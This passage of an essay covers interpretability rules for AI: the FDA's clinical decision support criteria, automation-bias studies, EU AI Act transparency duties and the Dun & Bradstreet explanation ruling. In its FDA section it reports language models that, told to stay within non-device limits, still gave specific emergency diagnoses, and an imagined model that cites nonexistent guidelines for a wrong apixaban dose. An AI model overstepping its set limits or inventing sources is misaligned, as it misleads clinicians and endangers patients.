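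The criterion's main weakness is that it concerns what the developer intends. Nobody has to show that clinicians review the basis for a recommendation, or that they could spot a bad recommendation if they did. The developer is also usually the first to judge whether its product meets the criterion, since exempt software doesn't go through FDA review.

### What the FDA expects software to show

The current interpretation is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January. It replaced a version issued on 6 January, from which it differs only by a minor correction. The guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the statute in other ways. For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

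- the intended use, the intended professional user and the intended patients;
- the medical information the software needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good it has to be;
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies;
- facts about the individual patient, and anything unknown, such as a missing or unexpected value.

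The first three items overlap with the source attributes. The fourth goes further because it appears with each recommendation, so a nurse could notice if the software has used last week's blood test. The FDA also tells developers to put the most relevant details first to avoid information overload, which is sensible given that people struggled with eight visible weights in the apartment-price experiments.

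In the FDA's examples, whether a program counts as a device can depend on what it discloses. Two of the examples describe programs that rank treatments by searching a database of clinical studies. The first, for cancer drugs, is not a device. It gives the doctor the full study reports, a summary of each study's strength, and the studies that best match the patient. The second, for depression, is a device because it doesn't provide the full reports or identify the closest matches. Its developer could apparently avoid device status by displaying more information, without changing the algorithm.

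In another example, a developer trained an algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The algorithm fails the test because clinicians can't tell which information it takes from the patient's record, whether the validation data were independent of the training data, or which variables most influenced a recommendation. An inspector could check for each of these faults. The FDA's guidance mentions machine learning only as one of several methods a developer might have to summarise, so the law firm Covington is nearly right to call it silent on AI.

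### Urgent decisions and automation bias

The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, however much the developer discloses, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for a program that predicts heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does intend to oversee the same program as a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis is also a device. Epic's first sepsis model would therefore be a device under this reading, even if every doctor in the hospital knew its weights.

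The restriction on time-critical decisions treats time as part of interpretability, as Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested, but it divides a continuous quantity into two categories. Covington notes that the FDA still hasn't defined when a decision is time-critical. The 6 January version moved the restriction from the third criterion to the fourth, where it fits better because a shortage of time affects whether someone can review a recommendation, not whether the software's output counts as a recommendation.

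The FDA's other concern is automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on suggestions from an automated system. A doctor might follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the software gave no warning. The FDA says this tendency grows when a decision is urgent. Cooley, another law firm, objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that doctors make urgent decisions all the time and that the FDA cites only a 2004 aeronautics paper as support.

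The citation is thin, but there is better evidence for automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The product was simulated and its error rate was high, so these figures probably don't apply to ordinary practice. But reading mammograms is not emergency work, which suggests that the FDA's restriction on urgent uses leaves out many situations where automation bias occurs.

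### One prescription, two programs

Consider an alert about apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. Xu (2026), in *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, gives the prescribing rule for patients with a common type of irregular heartbeat. The usual dose is 5 mg twice a day, but a doctor should halve it if at least two of three conditions hold: the patient is 80 or older, weighs 60 kg or less, or has a blood creatinine level of at least 1.5 mg/dL, a sign of weak kidneys. A program can apply the rule by counting:

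number of conditions met = [age ≥ 80] + [weight ≤ 60] + [creatinine ≥ 1.5]

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Xu's imagined patient is 82, weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.7, so the count is 3 and the right dose is 2.5 mg.

Such an alert should meet the fourth criterion easily. It can display the three values beside their limits and link to the drug's current labelling, so a doctor could check the result in seconds. If the creatinine result were missing, the alert could show that it is missing and that the patient already meets two conditions, so the recommendation would not change. The FDA lists drug recommendations that follow approved labelling among its examples of non-device software, provided they also meet this criterion.

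Software can be a device under the FDA's test even if its rules are simple. The FDA treats software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin as non-device. Software that estimates the risk of digoxin poisoning and indicates an antidote is a device because it gives a specific directive for an urgent decision, even though a developer could write either program as a few rules.

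Suppose the doctor asks a language model instead. In Xu's scenario, the model reads the patient's details correctly but recommends 5 mg on the grounds that the patient doesn't qualify for a lower dose, and it cites guideline wording that doesn't exist. To a busy doctor, this answer could look better supported than the alert.

| What the FDA recommends showing | Rule-based dose alert | Language model that cites guidelines |
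|---|---|---|
| Use, users and patients | Easy to state | Hard to limit if doctors can ask anything |
| Inputs | Three values | Potentially the whole record and the doctor's question |
| Development and validation | The labelling, and tests that the program applies it correctly | Broad training data, and tests on only a sample of possible questions |
| The individual patient | Each value beside its limit | Patient details and quoted passages, which may be wrong or incomplete |

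Xu argues that language models fail the fourth criterion for three reasons. The real basis for an answer is a long series of probability calculations that no clinician can inspect. The models can invent citations, or cite real documents that don't support the claim. A confident answer hides how uncertain the model was.

The first reason seems too strict. If a model quotes the labelling accurately and the doctor reads it, the doctor can judge the dose without knowing how the model found the passage. Faithfulness, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, matters less when the clinician can verify the conclusion separately. The point about citations is more serious, because a doctor has to open every source to find any that don't support the answer. Even then, the doctor won't see a relevant guideline that the model left out.

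A developer could reduce these problems by limiting the model to a fixed set of guidelines, displaying the exact passage beside each claim, and restricting it to non-urgent decisions. That version could plausibly qualify as non-device software. An open-ended chatbot would have much more trouble qualifying, partly because users can ask it about emergencies. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, instructed two models to stay within the limits for non-device software, then asked them about cases such as cardiac arrest and sepsis. Both often gave specific diagnoses or treatments anyway. Those models are more than two years old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better, but a developer would need to test this.

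### Whether an explanation exposes a bad recommendation

The fourth criterion rests on the assumption that a clinician who can see the basis for a recommendation can judge it. Jabbour and colleagues tested a version of this assumption in a 2023 *JAMA* experiment. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and showed them descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. For each patient, participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

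According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, participants first assessed two patients without help, then six with predictions from an AI model, and finally one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

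The explanations were heat maps of the X-rays. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of low bone density, which are unrelated to pneumonia. The researchers expected clinicians to notice this and ignore the prediction.

Without AI, participants made the right judgment 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

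| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations recovered about 2.3 of the points of accuracy lost to the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the true effect could be a modest benefit, nothing or a small harm. Most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing conditions patients didn't have.

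The figures also show how much depends on the quality of the model. If it behaves like the biased model in a share *s* of cases, clinicians who see explanations do worse than they would without AI once

9.1 × *s* > 4.4 × (1 − *s*)

which happens when *s* is above roughly one third. That threshold is imprecise, but it means that a hospital needs to know how often the model is wrong, which a heat map can't show.

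This is good evidence against relying on heat maps to catch errors, but only indirect evidence against the FDA's test. Software that analyses X-rays fails the first criterion, so it is a device regardless of what it explains. The FDA also recommends showing information such as validation results and relevant facts about the patient, and a heat map provides little of this. The participants were younger than average and completed a web survey, with no real patient to examine. As Jabbour told Malcom and Smith, clinicians have to understand what an explanation means before it can help them.

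Later studies also mostly find that explanations add little protection. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviews a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but the further gain was not statistically significant. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can even increase trust in wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), whose participants were not necessarily clinicians, found that written explanations made people more likely to accept correct advice (74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%) but no more likely to reject wrong advice.

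This pattern makes studies that report a benefit harder to interpret. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) found such a benefit, but the study included only cases in which the advice was correct. In those cases, an explanation that merely made the advice more persuasive would also improve accuracy.

### When clinicians do catch errors

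Clinicians can sometimes correct poor advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six difficult cases and asked them to choose fluids and drugs to support blood pressure. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible choice. For all but one of their cases, the physicians saw AI advice in one of three formats.

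| Advice | Optimal choices by physicians | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommendation did far better than the recommendation. When the advice was poor, they often chose a similar but better treatment, and a few wrote that the advice made them think harder about the patient. They still showed some automation bias, because they moved towards the exact treatment suggested about as much when it was poor as when it was good.

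The experiment varied the format of the advice, not the explanation, and no format differed significantly from working without AI. It still bears on the FDA's third criterion. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA expected non-device software to offer a list of options, partly so that clinicians would decide for themselves. Since January 2026, it has not intended to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Sivaraman and colleagues found no sign that a list protects physicians' judgment better than a single recommendation does. Sepsis treatment is urgent, though, so the result may not apply to the slower decisions for which the exemption is available.

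The most encouraging result for language models comes from *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), a randomised trial of a medical model called AMIE. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (made-up statements) in 6.5% of its responses. They usually identified these, and cardiologists using the model made fewer errors overall. Because the cardiologists reported the hallucinations themselves, the 6.5% may omit some that nobody noticed.

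In one case, the model described a feature of a heart scan that the scan's findings did not explicitly mention. A cardiologist can check a claim like that against the record, whereas a heat map over an X-ray leaves the clinician to work out what the model detected there and why it mattered. This difference may explain why clinicians caught errors in one study and missed them in the other, although the tasks and models differed too much to be sure. If so, the FDA has good reason to emphasise patient facts and identifiable sources over explanations of how a model works internally.

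Automation bias may also be weaker in real clinics than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), a trial with real patients, compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment with those of physicians who did not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, which suggests that the physicians weren't copying the chatbot. But the comparison can't show whether they would have noticed a serious mistake.

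The FDA acknowledges that some developers may need usability testing to show that their software meets the fourth criterion. A developer could include recommendations it knows to be wrong, as Dratsch and colleagues did, and count how many the intended users reject. For the apixaban model, the developer might report that pharmacists caught 18 of 20 wrong doses and junior doctors caught 11. The FDA would still have to decide whether the software was a device, but it could base that decision on how well each group reviewed the recommendations.

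## The EU AI Act's duty to make outputs interpretable

Under the FDA's fourth criterion, software that lets a clinician review its recommendations can be exempt from device regulation. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 instead makes something close to interpretability a duty. The provider of a high-risk system (the company that develops and supplies it) must enable the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to interpret the system's outputs. This duty is worded as a matter of degree, but the provider must also declare that the system complies, which is a yes-or-no statement. Many providers will assess their own systems.

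A system is high-risk if Annex III of the Act lists its use, or if it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs outside safety checks under the laws in Annex I. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates loan applicants, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. The Commission wants such systems regulated because people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision, so they may struggle to judge whether it treated a job applicant unfairly.

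### What providers owe deployers

Article 13 is the closest the Act comes to an interpretability requirement. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must also ensure an appropriate "type and degree" of transparency and supply instructions that are correct, clear and comprehensible to deployers.

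The instructions have to cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, anything known to affect that accuracy, and known risks. "Where applicable", they must also describe what the system can do to help explain its output and give information that helps deployers interpret it. The article doesn't define when these two items apply, so a provider whose system gives no explanations could argue that it can leave out the item on explanations. The US source attributes were stricter here, because a developer without outside test results had to mark those results as unavailable.

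Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system for the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. The word "correctly" is useful because someone can test whether an overseer's interpretation is correct. For example, an overseer is wrong to read a score of 62 as a 62% chance of success if the score is really a ranking. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

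Article 11 requires technical documentation for public authorities and for notified bodies, which are independent organisations that assess products. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the required contents, which include the system's general logic, the reasons for key design choices, what the system optimises for, and signed test reports. Under these requirements, Canada's Employment Insurance team would have had to justify using a random forest. The provider must also assess which technical measures deployers need to interpret the outputs.

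None of these duties is a checkbox in the sense defined earlier, since each has an audience and can be met to different degrees. However, the audience for Articles 13 and 14 is limited to the deployer. A recruiter must be able to interpret a CV score, but these articles don't require that the job applicant can. Article 86 separately gives some affected people a right to an explanation.

### What would be sufficient

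Suppose a company sells software that scores CVs from 0 to 100. In this invented example, its instructions could explain the scores in either of two ways:

- "Higher scores indicate a better match with the job."
- "In tests, employers interviewed about 40% of candidates who scored between 60 and 65. Differences of less than six points are not meaningful. Scores are less accurate for translated CVs. In a trial, 24 of 30 recruiters interpreted the scores correctly."

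The one-line version is clear and could well be true, but a recruiter can't tell from it how far to rely on a score of 62. The longer version provides graded evidence, but it isn't very strong because the trial had only 30 recruiters. The share of all recruiters who would interpret the scores correctly could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 90%. Grady complained that a provider couldn't know how to demonstrate compliance with the original proposal, and that complaint still applies because Article 13 doesn't specify what share would be enough.

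Neither version explains why a particular candidate scored 62, and researchers disagree about whether the Act requires such an explanation. In *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2025) argues that information about a system's characteristics, capabilities and limits can generally satisfy Article 13, and that explanations of individual outputs, or models that are interpretable by design, would be necessary only in particular fields. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) read Articles 13 and 14 as covering both the whole model and its individual outputs.

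The wording of Article 13 slightly favours Schnurr's reading. People can interpret an output without knowing what produced it, as they do when a weather forecast gives a 70% chance of rain. But Article 14 refers to "interpretation tools and methods", which suggests legislators expected at least some systems to come with explanations.

### The new timetable

Deployers can't yet rely on any of these duties because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026), six days before the duties for Annex III systems would have started. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 13* page gives the new dates.

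| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products regulated under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission proposed a delay in 2025, arguing that standards and guidance were late and that this could significantly raise compliance costs.

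The amendments may also narrow the duties for regulated products. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission can limit parts of Articles 9 to 15 where product law provides equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this affects. Until then, a company that makes AI for medical devices can't be sure which transparency duties it will face.

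### How a matter of degree becomes a yes

For most Annex III uses, providers assess their own systems through "internal control", without a notified body, according to the law firm page Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*. The exception is biometric systems, which sometimes need outside assessment. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* lists the steps. The provider verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the requirements, and checks that its development process matched the documentation. It must also draw up a declaration of conformity.

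So the company that wrote "Higher scores indicate a better match" also decides whether that sentence is sufficient. No step requires it to watch a recruiter interpret a score. A public authority can examine the documentation later, which gives providers some reason to be careful. But, as with the US source attributes, a blank item is easier to detect than a poor answer, so providers have a stronger incentive to answer every item than to answer well.

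Standard forms could add to this incentive. The 2026 amendments let small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger "small mid-caps", supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form that the Commission will design. Notified bodies must accept the form, though they can presumably still object to what a company writes on it. A box labelled "measures to help users interpret outputs" would encourage answers like Aidoc's "Explainability and transparency by design". Requiring the number of users tested, and the share who interpreted the output correctly, would make such answers harder to give, but the form would cost small companies more to complete.

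Official guidance may help providers write better answers. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a guide of more than 50 pages on what the technical documentation should contain and how to structure it.

The Act also doesn't specify how much knowledge the audience should be assumed to have. Its amended Article 4 requires providers and deployers to support AI literacy among their staff, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Instructions that a large bank's analysts understand may confuse a small shop owner who uses the same recruitment software, so the provider has to decide which of them to write for.

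### The unfinished standards

Technical standards could settle some of these questions. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard that the Commission has requested and officially cited, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting one called the AI trustworthiness framework, or EN 18229, and have reorganised it several times:

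- In 2024, Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight together, according to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229:2025*, a page from Serbia's standards institute.
- In March 2026, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) listed transparency and human oversight as a joint Part 3.
- In May 2026, Part 1 went to national standards bodies for comment with only logging left in it, as CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows.
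- In August 2026, Germany's standards institute published a draft of Part 3 on human oversight alone and took comments until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

Transparency now has its own draft, Part 2. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* says the draft provides "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" and is not specific to any sector. A standard that general is unlikely to specify what a radiologist needs to see, or how many recruiters must interpret a score correctly. An assessor would probably check instead that the provider had identified its users, written instructions for them and recorded its reasons. These checks are worth making, but a provider could pass all of them with the one-line instruction about CV scores. The final standard could prevent this by requiring providers to test their instructions on users.

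The public may struggle to find out what assessors check, because standards bodies usually sell their documents. DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft on human oversight.

In 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a document on explainability, which it uses as an umbrella term. The document describes explanation methods and relates them to what different groups want to achieve with them. An assessor could use it to ask whether a provider's method suits its stated purpose. But it offers guidance without setting a pass mark, and following it doesn't by itself create a presumption that a system complies with the Act.

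### Model contract clauses for public buyers

A city or ministry that buys AI can write its own requirements into the contract without waiting for the standards. Naves (2023), in *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence*, drafted clauses for this purpose while the Act was still being negotiated, based on ones the City of Amsterdam developed in 2018. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) aligned them with the adopted Act. Buyers can choose whether to use them. The Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* page also offers a commentary and a lighter version for AI systems that aren't high-risk.

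The update weakened several of the transparency provisions.

| Subject | 2023 draft | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | The buyer can "reasonably understand the system's functioning" | The buyer can interpret the output and use it appropriately |
| Aim of the transparency measures | The buyer can explain decisions to the people affected | Not specified |
| The measures themselves (Annex E) | Blank | Blank |
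| Help with explaining an individual result | Required, including the key factors and the input changes that would alter the result | Optional, including the main elements of the decision |
| Instructions for use | The degree to which the system can explain its decisions | The system's capacity to help explain its output, "where applicable" |

The change to the instructions matters most here because a supplier using the 2023 draft had to report a degree, while one using the 2025 version can argue that the item doesn't apply.

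In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement law scholar Sanchez-Graells called the 2023 clauses "primarily an empty regulatory shell". Annex E is supposed to list the transparency measures, but contains only an instruction to describe them. Sanchez-Graells expects most buyers either to cite a standard there or to negotiate the content with suppliers, who know more and will make sure they can easily comply. The few buyers with enough expertise to write good measures would have little need for model clauses. Sanchez-Graells considered the 2025 update "really minor" and proposed a library of worked-out options for the annexes.

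This criticism of Annex E is fair, since a buyer who leaves the annex blank gets little more than the Act already provides. But Sanchez-Graells is too generous in concluding that the content hadn't really changed, because help with explaining individual results went from required to optional.

The clauses also require the supplier to test before delivery whether the system complies with them, using metrics and thresholds set in advance. The supplier must run the test on the buyer's premises or systems if the buyer asks. A city could set a definite test by writing in Annex E that at least 16 of 20 caseworkers must correctly interpret ten sample outputs. It could also audit the supplier once a year and publish the conclusions. A small city could do this much more easily if the Commission's library existed and had a suitable test to copy.

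Restoring the 2023 wording on individual results would not by itself make explanations reliable. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old with \$4,000 in the bank who is refused a loan and told to increase the balance to \$14,000. If the applicant saves for two years and reapplies, a bank using a complex model such as a random forest could refuse again because the applicant is now 34, or even because the balance has risen above \$14,000. The explanation was correct for the exact figures in it, but the applicant could not know whether it held for other ages or balances.

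Günther and colleagues want providers to attach a card with this missing information. In their example, which uses a decision tree trained on German credit data, an applicant is advised to save 100 marks. According to the card, the advice holds for any larger amount as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, but a change of job might alter the decision. An applicant can act on this, and a provider could include similar cards in the instructions that Article 13 requires.

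### Scoring explanation methods against the Act

Sovrano and colleagues tried to rate how well different explanation methods meet the Act's requirements. They selected ten post-hoc methods that at least ten of 30 recent survey papers had discussed, and rated each from 1 to 5 on seven properties:

- Faithfulness: the explanation includes only inputs that influenced the output, misses none that did, and covers the model's full reasoning.
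- Robustness: similar cases get similar explanations, and nobody can easily manipulate them.
- Complexity: the explanation is short, or it is detailed. The Act's provisions differ on which of these they need.

ChatGPT produced the initial ratings, and the researchers checked them against the literature and changed every one. A legal expert on the team determined which properties each provision requires. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. Each group's score is the weighted average of its ratings, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the scores for the groups that the provision requires.

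SHAP, a common form of feature attribution, divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. It received 5, 5 and 3 for faithfulness and 4 and 4 for robustness. For Articles 13 and 14, after dividing each rating by 5:

- Faithfulness: (0.75 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6) / 2.5 = 0.88
- Robustness: (0.8 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.80
- Overall: (0.88 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.84

The table shows the three methods with the best overall scores, then two other well-known methods whose scores come from applying the same formula to the study's ratings.

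| Method | What it produces | Articles 13 and 14 | Article 11 and Annex IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | A share of the credit for each input | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| RuleSHAP | A set of rules chosen with the help of SHAP | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Partial dependence plot | A curve of the average prediction as one input changes | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Decision tree fitted to the model's outputs | If-then rules | 0.42 | 0.61 |
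| LIME | A simple model that imitates the original around one case | 0.30 | Excluded |

LIME is not in the last column because it explains only individual predictions, and the researchers read Annex IV as requiring an account of the whole model.

The researchers found that raising or lowering the legal weights by up to 0.2 didn't change the ranking of methods. The ratings are much more doubtful because they rest on the researchers' judgment. Günther and colleagues report that SHAP can be uninformative about complex models because its results may be unstable. If this justified lowering each 5 for faithfulness to a 3, and the 4 for giving similar cases similar explanations to a 2, SHAP's overall score for Articles 13 and 14 would fall to 0.60, below that of the partial dependence plot, though RuleSHAP would probably lose points too.

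SHAP's score of 0.84 also doesn't mean that it is 84% compliant, because the scale starts at 1 and a method with none of the required properties would still score 0.20. Sovrano and colleagues offer the scores as a guide for choosing a method and acknowledge that the scores don't prove compliance.

The study's most serious gap is its neglect of the audience for explanations. No deployers took part, and the score for Articles 13 and 14 gives no weight to whether an explanation is short, although Article 13 requires comprehensible instructions. A recruiter might learn less from 200 SHAP values than from one rule. The researchers wanted to avoid the "all-or-nothing artefacts of Boolean checklists", and their scoring avoids them when rating methods. But a provider could still turn the result into a yes-or-no check by writing "explanation method: SHAP" on a form and treating the matter as settled.

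### The case for flexible wording

Schnurr gives the best defence of the Act's vagueness. High-risk systems process tables, images, text and video, for purposes ranging from scoring exams to assisting surgeons. A threshold that suits one use may be impossible to meet in another, and the technology changes quickly.

Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, in a project supported by Amazon, Microsoft, other companies and two national regulators. Technology companies may well prefer flexible rules, but Schnurr acknowledges that ambiguity can cause uncertainty, inconsistent practice and higher costs.

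The defence is weaker where Schnurr claims that more interpretable models regularly predict less accurately, which would be a reason not to demand much interpretability. The evidence Rudin collected suggests that the loss of accuracy is often small for tabular data, which credit scoring and much recruitment software rely on. Those who write guidance for these fields could therefore reasonably expect providers to compare their model with an interpretable one.

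Schnurr proposes keeping the law general and writing detailed guidance for each field on which uses need an interpretable model, which need post-hoc explanations, and how to test accuracy. This seems right, and the guidance could also include tests of whether users understand the outputs. An exam board could check whether teachers can tell a borderline score from a clear fail, and a hospital could check whether surgeons notice when an output is uncertain. Schnurr also wants deployers to report problems to providers, who would then update the instructions for everyone. If recruiters kept treating a three-point difference between candidates as meaningful, the provider of the CV software would hear about it and could rewrite its instructions.

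## The Dun & Bradstreet ruling on explaining a credit refusal

Article 13 of the AI Act serves the organisation that uses an AI system, so it does little for a person the organisation turns down. In the EU, that person's right to an explanation comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The leading judgment on what the explanation must contain is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. The case began when a customer was refused a phone contract costing €10 a month.

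### How the case reached the Court

An Austrian mobile operator refused to sign or extend a contract with a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated credit check rated her too high a risk. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments, had run the check. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the check. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that because of its trade secrets it did not have to disclose anything more.

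Dun & Bradstreet had told CK little more than that certain socio-demographic data about her had "equal weighting" in her score. The score it showed her indicated very good credit, although the operator had refused her on the grounds that she could not pay €10 a month. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the company had broken the GDPR. The decision became final, but Vienna's city council, which had to enforce it, concluded that Dun & Bradstreet had already done enough, even though the company had given CK no further information since the ruling.

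CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, which asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the information. Such a list could expose other people's data and the formula. In 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much disclosure the GDPR required.

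### What the company has to explain

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A company can still make such a decision if a contract makes it necessary or the person consents, but the person can then ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union read the two articles together and concluded that the information is mainly meant to let people contest the decision, which they can't properly do without understanding the reasons for it.

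The Court therefore recognised a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach a particular result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must let the person tell which of their data the company used. The complexity of its system doesn't excuse a company from giving this explanation.

A complex formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Most patients would learn almost nothing from the 12 weights of the pneumonia model described earlier, although a statistician would learn a great deal. "Equal weighting" is short and clear, but CK couldn't tell from it why a customer with a very good score had failed the check, and the Court held that the company must explain the discrepancy. The Court also suggested that it could be enough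 to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation.

A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person sees. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court ruled this out because a national law can't decide the result before the interests in each case are weighed.

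The words "actually applied" come close to requiring faithfulness, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. But the Vienna court had also asked whether CK should receive enough information to verify the explanation herself, and the Court's answer does not require this. CK can check her own data under another part of Article 15, and a judge can inspect the formula. If nobody complains, though, a company that gives a clear but false explanation may well face no consequences.

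### Later rulings and two newer laws

Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the credit agencies' trade body about the judgment 12 days later. German courts have since applied the same right in more detail. In *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025), the regional court LG Bayreuth ordered a credit agency to state how each item of data had entered a customer's score and how much weight it had carried.

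Germany's top civil court was more cautious in October 2026. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the credit bureau SCHUFA won four appeals, and a lower court must now examine whether each score determined how a bank or shop treated the customer. Where it did, SCHUFA has to explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. It can't refuse simply by calling its method a business secret.

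Two newer EU laws contain similar rights.

| Law | When it applies | What the person can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Decisions based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and expected consequences |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic, the risks and the effect on the decision |
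| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on most Annex III high-risk systems, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or rights | A clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Article 86 covers decisions in which a person also took part, which the word "solely" in the GDPR might exclude. But it applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't provide the right to an explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive displaces Article 86 for credit scoring. The words "to the extent" suggest that Article 86 could still fill any gaps the directive leaves. The directive's rules apply from 20 November 2026, according to *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026).

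All three laws specify an audience, so none is a checkbox in the sense defined earlier. But none requires a company to test whether the people it refuses understand its explanations. A compliance officer could still reduce the duty to the question "explanation supplied?" and answer yes by attaching the output of standard software.

### Dividing a refusal between two inputs

A lender that uses logistic regression can read the weights from its formula. Random forests have no such weights, so a lender using one would probably turn to a feature attribution method such as SHAP. SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result among its contributors.

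Suppose a lender calculates a score from yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of euros:

score = 40 + income − 2 × debt

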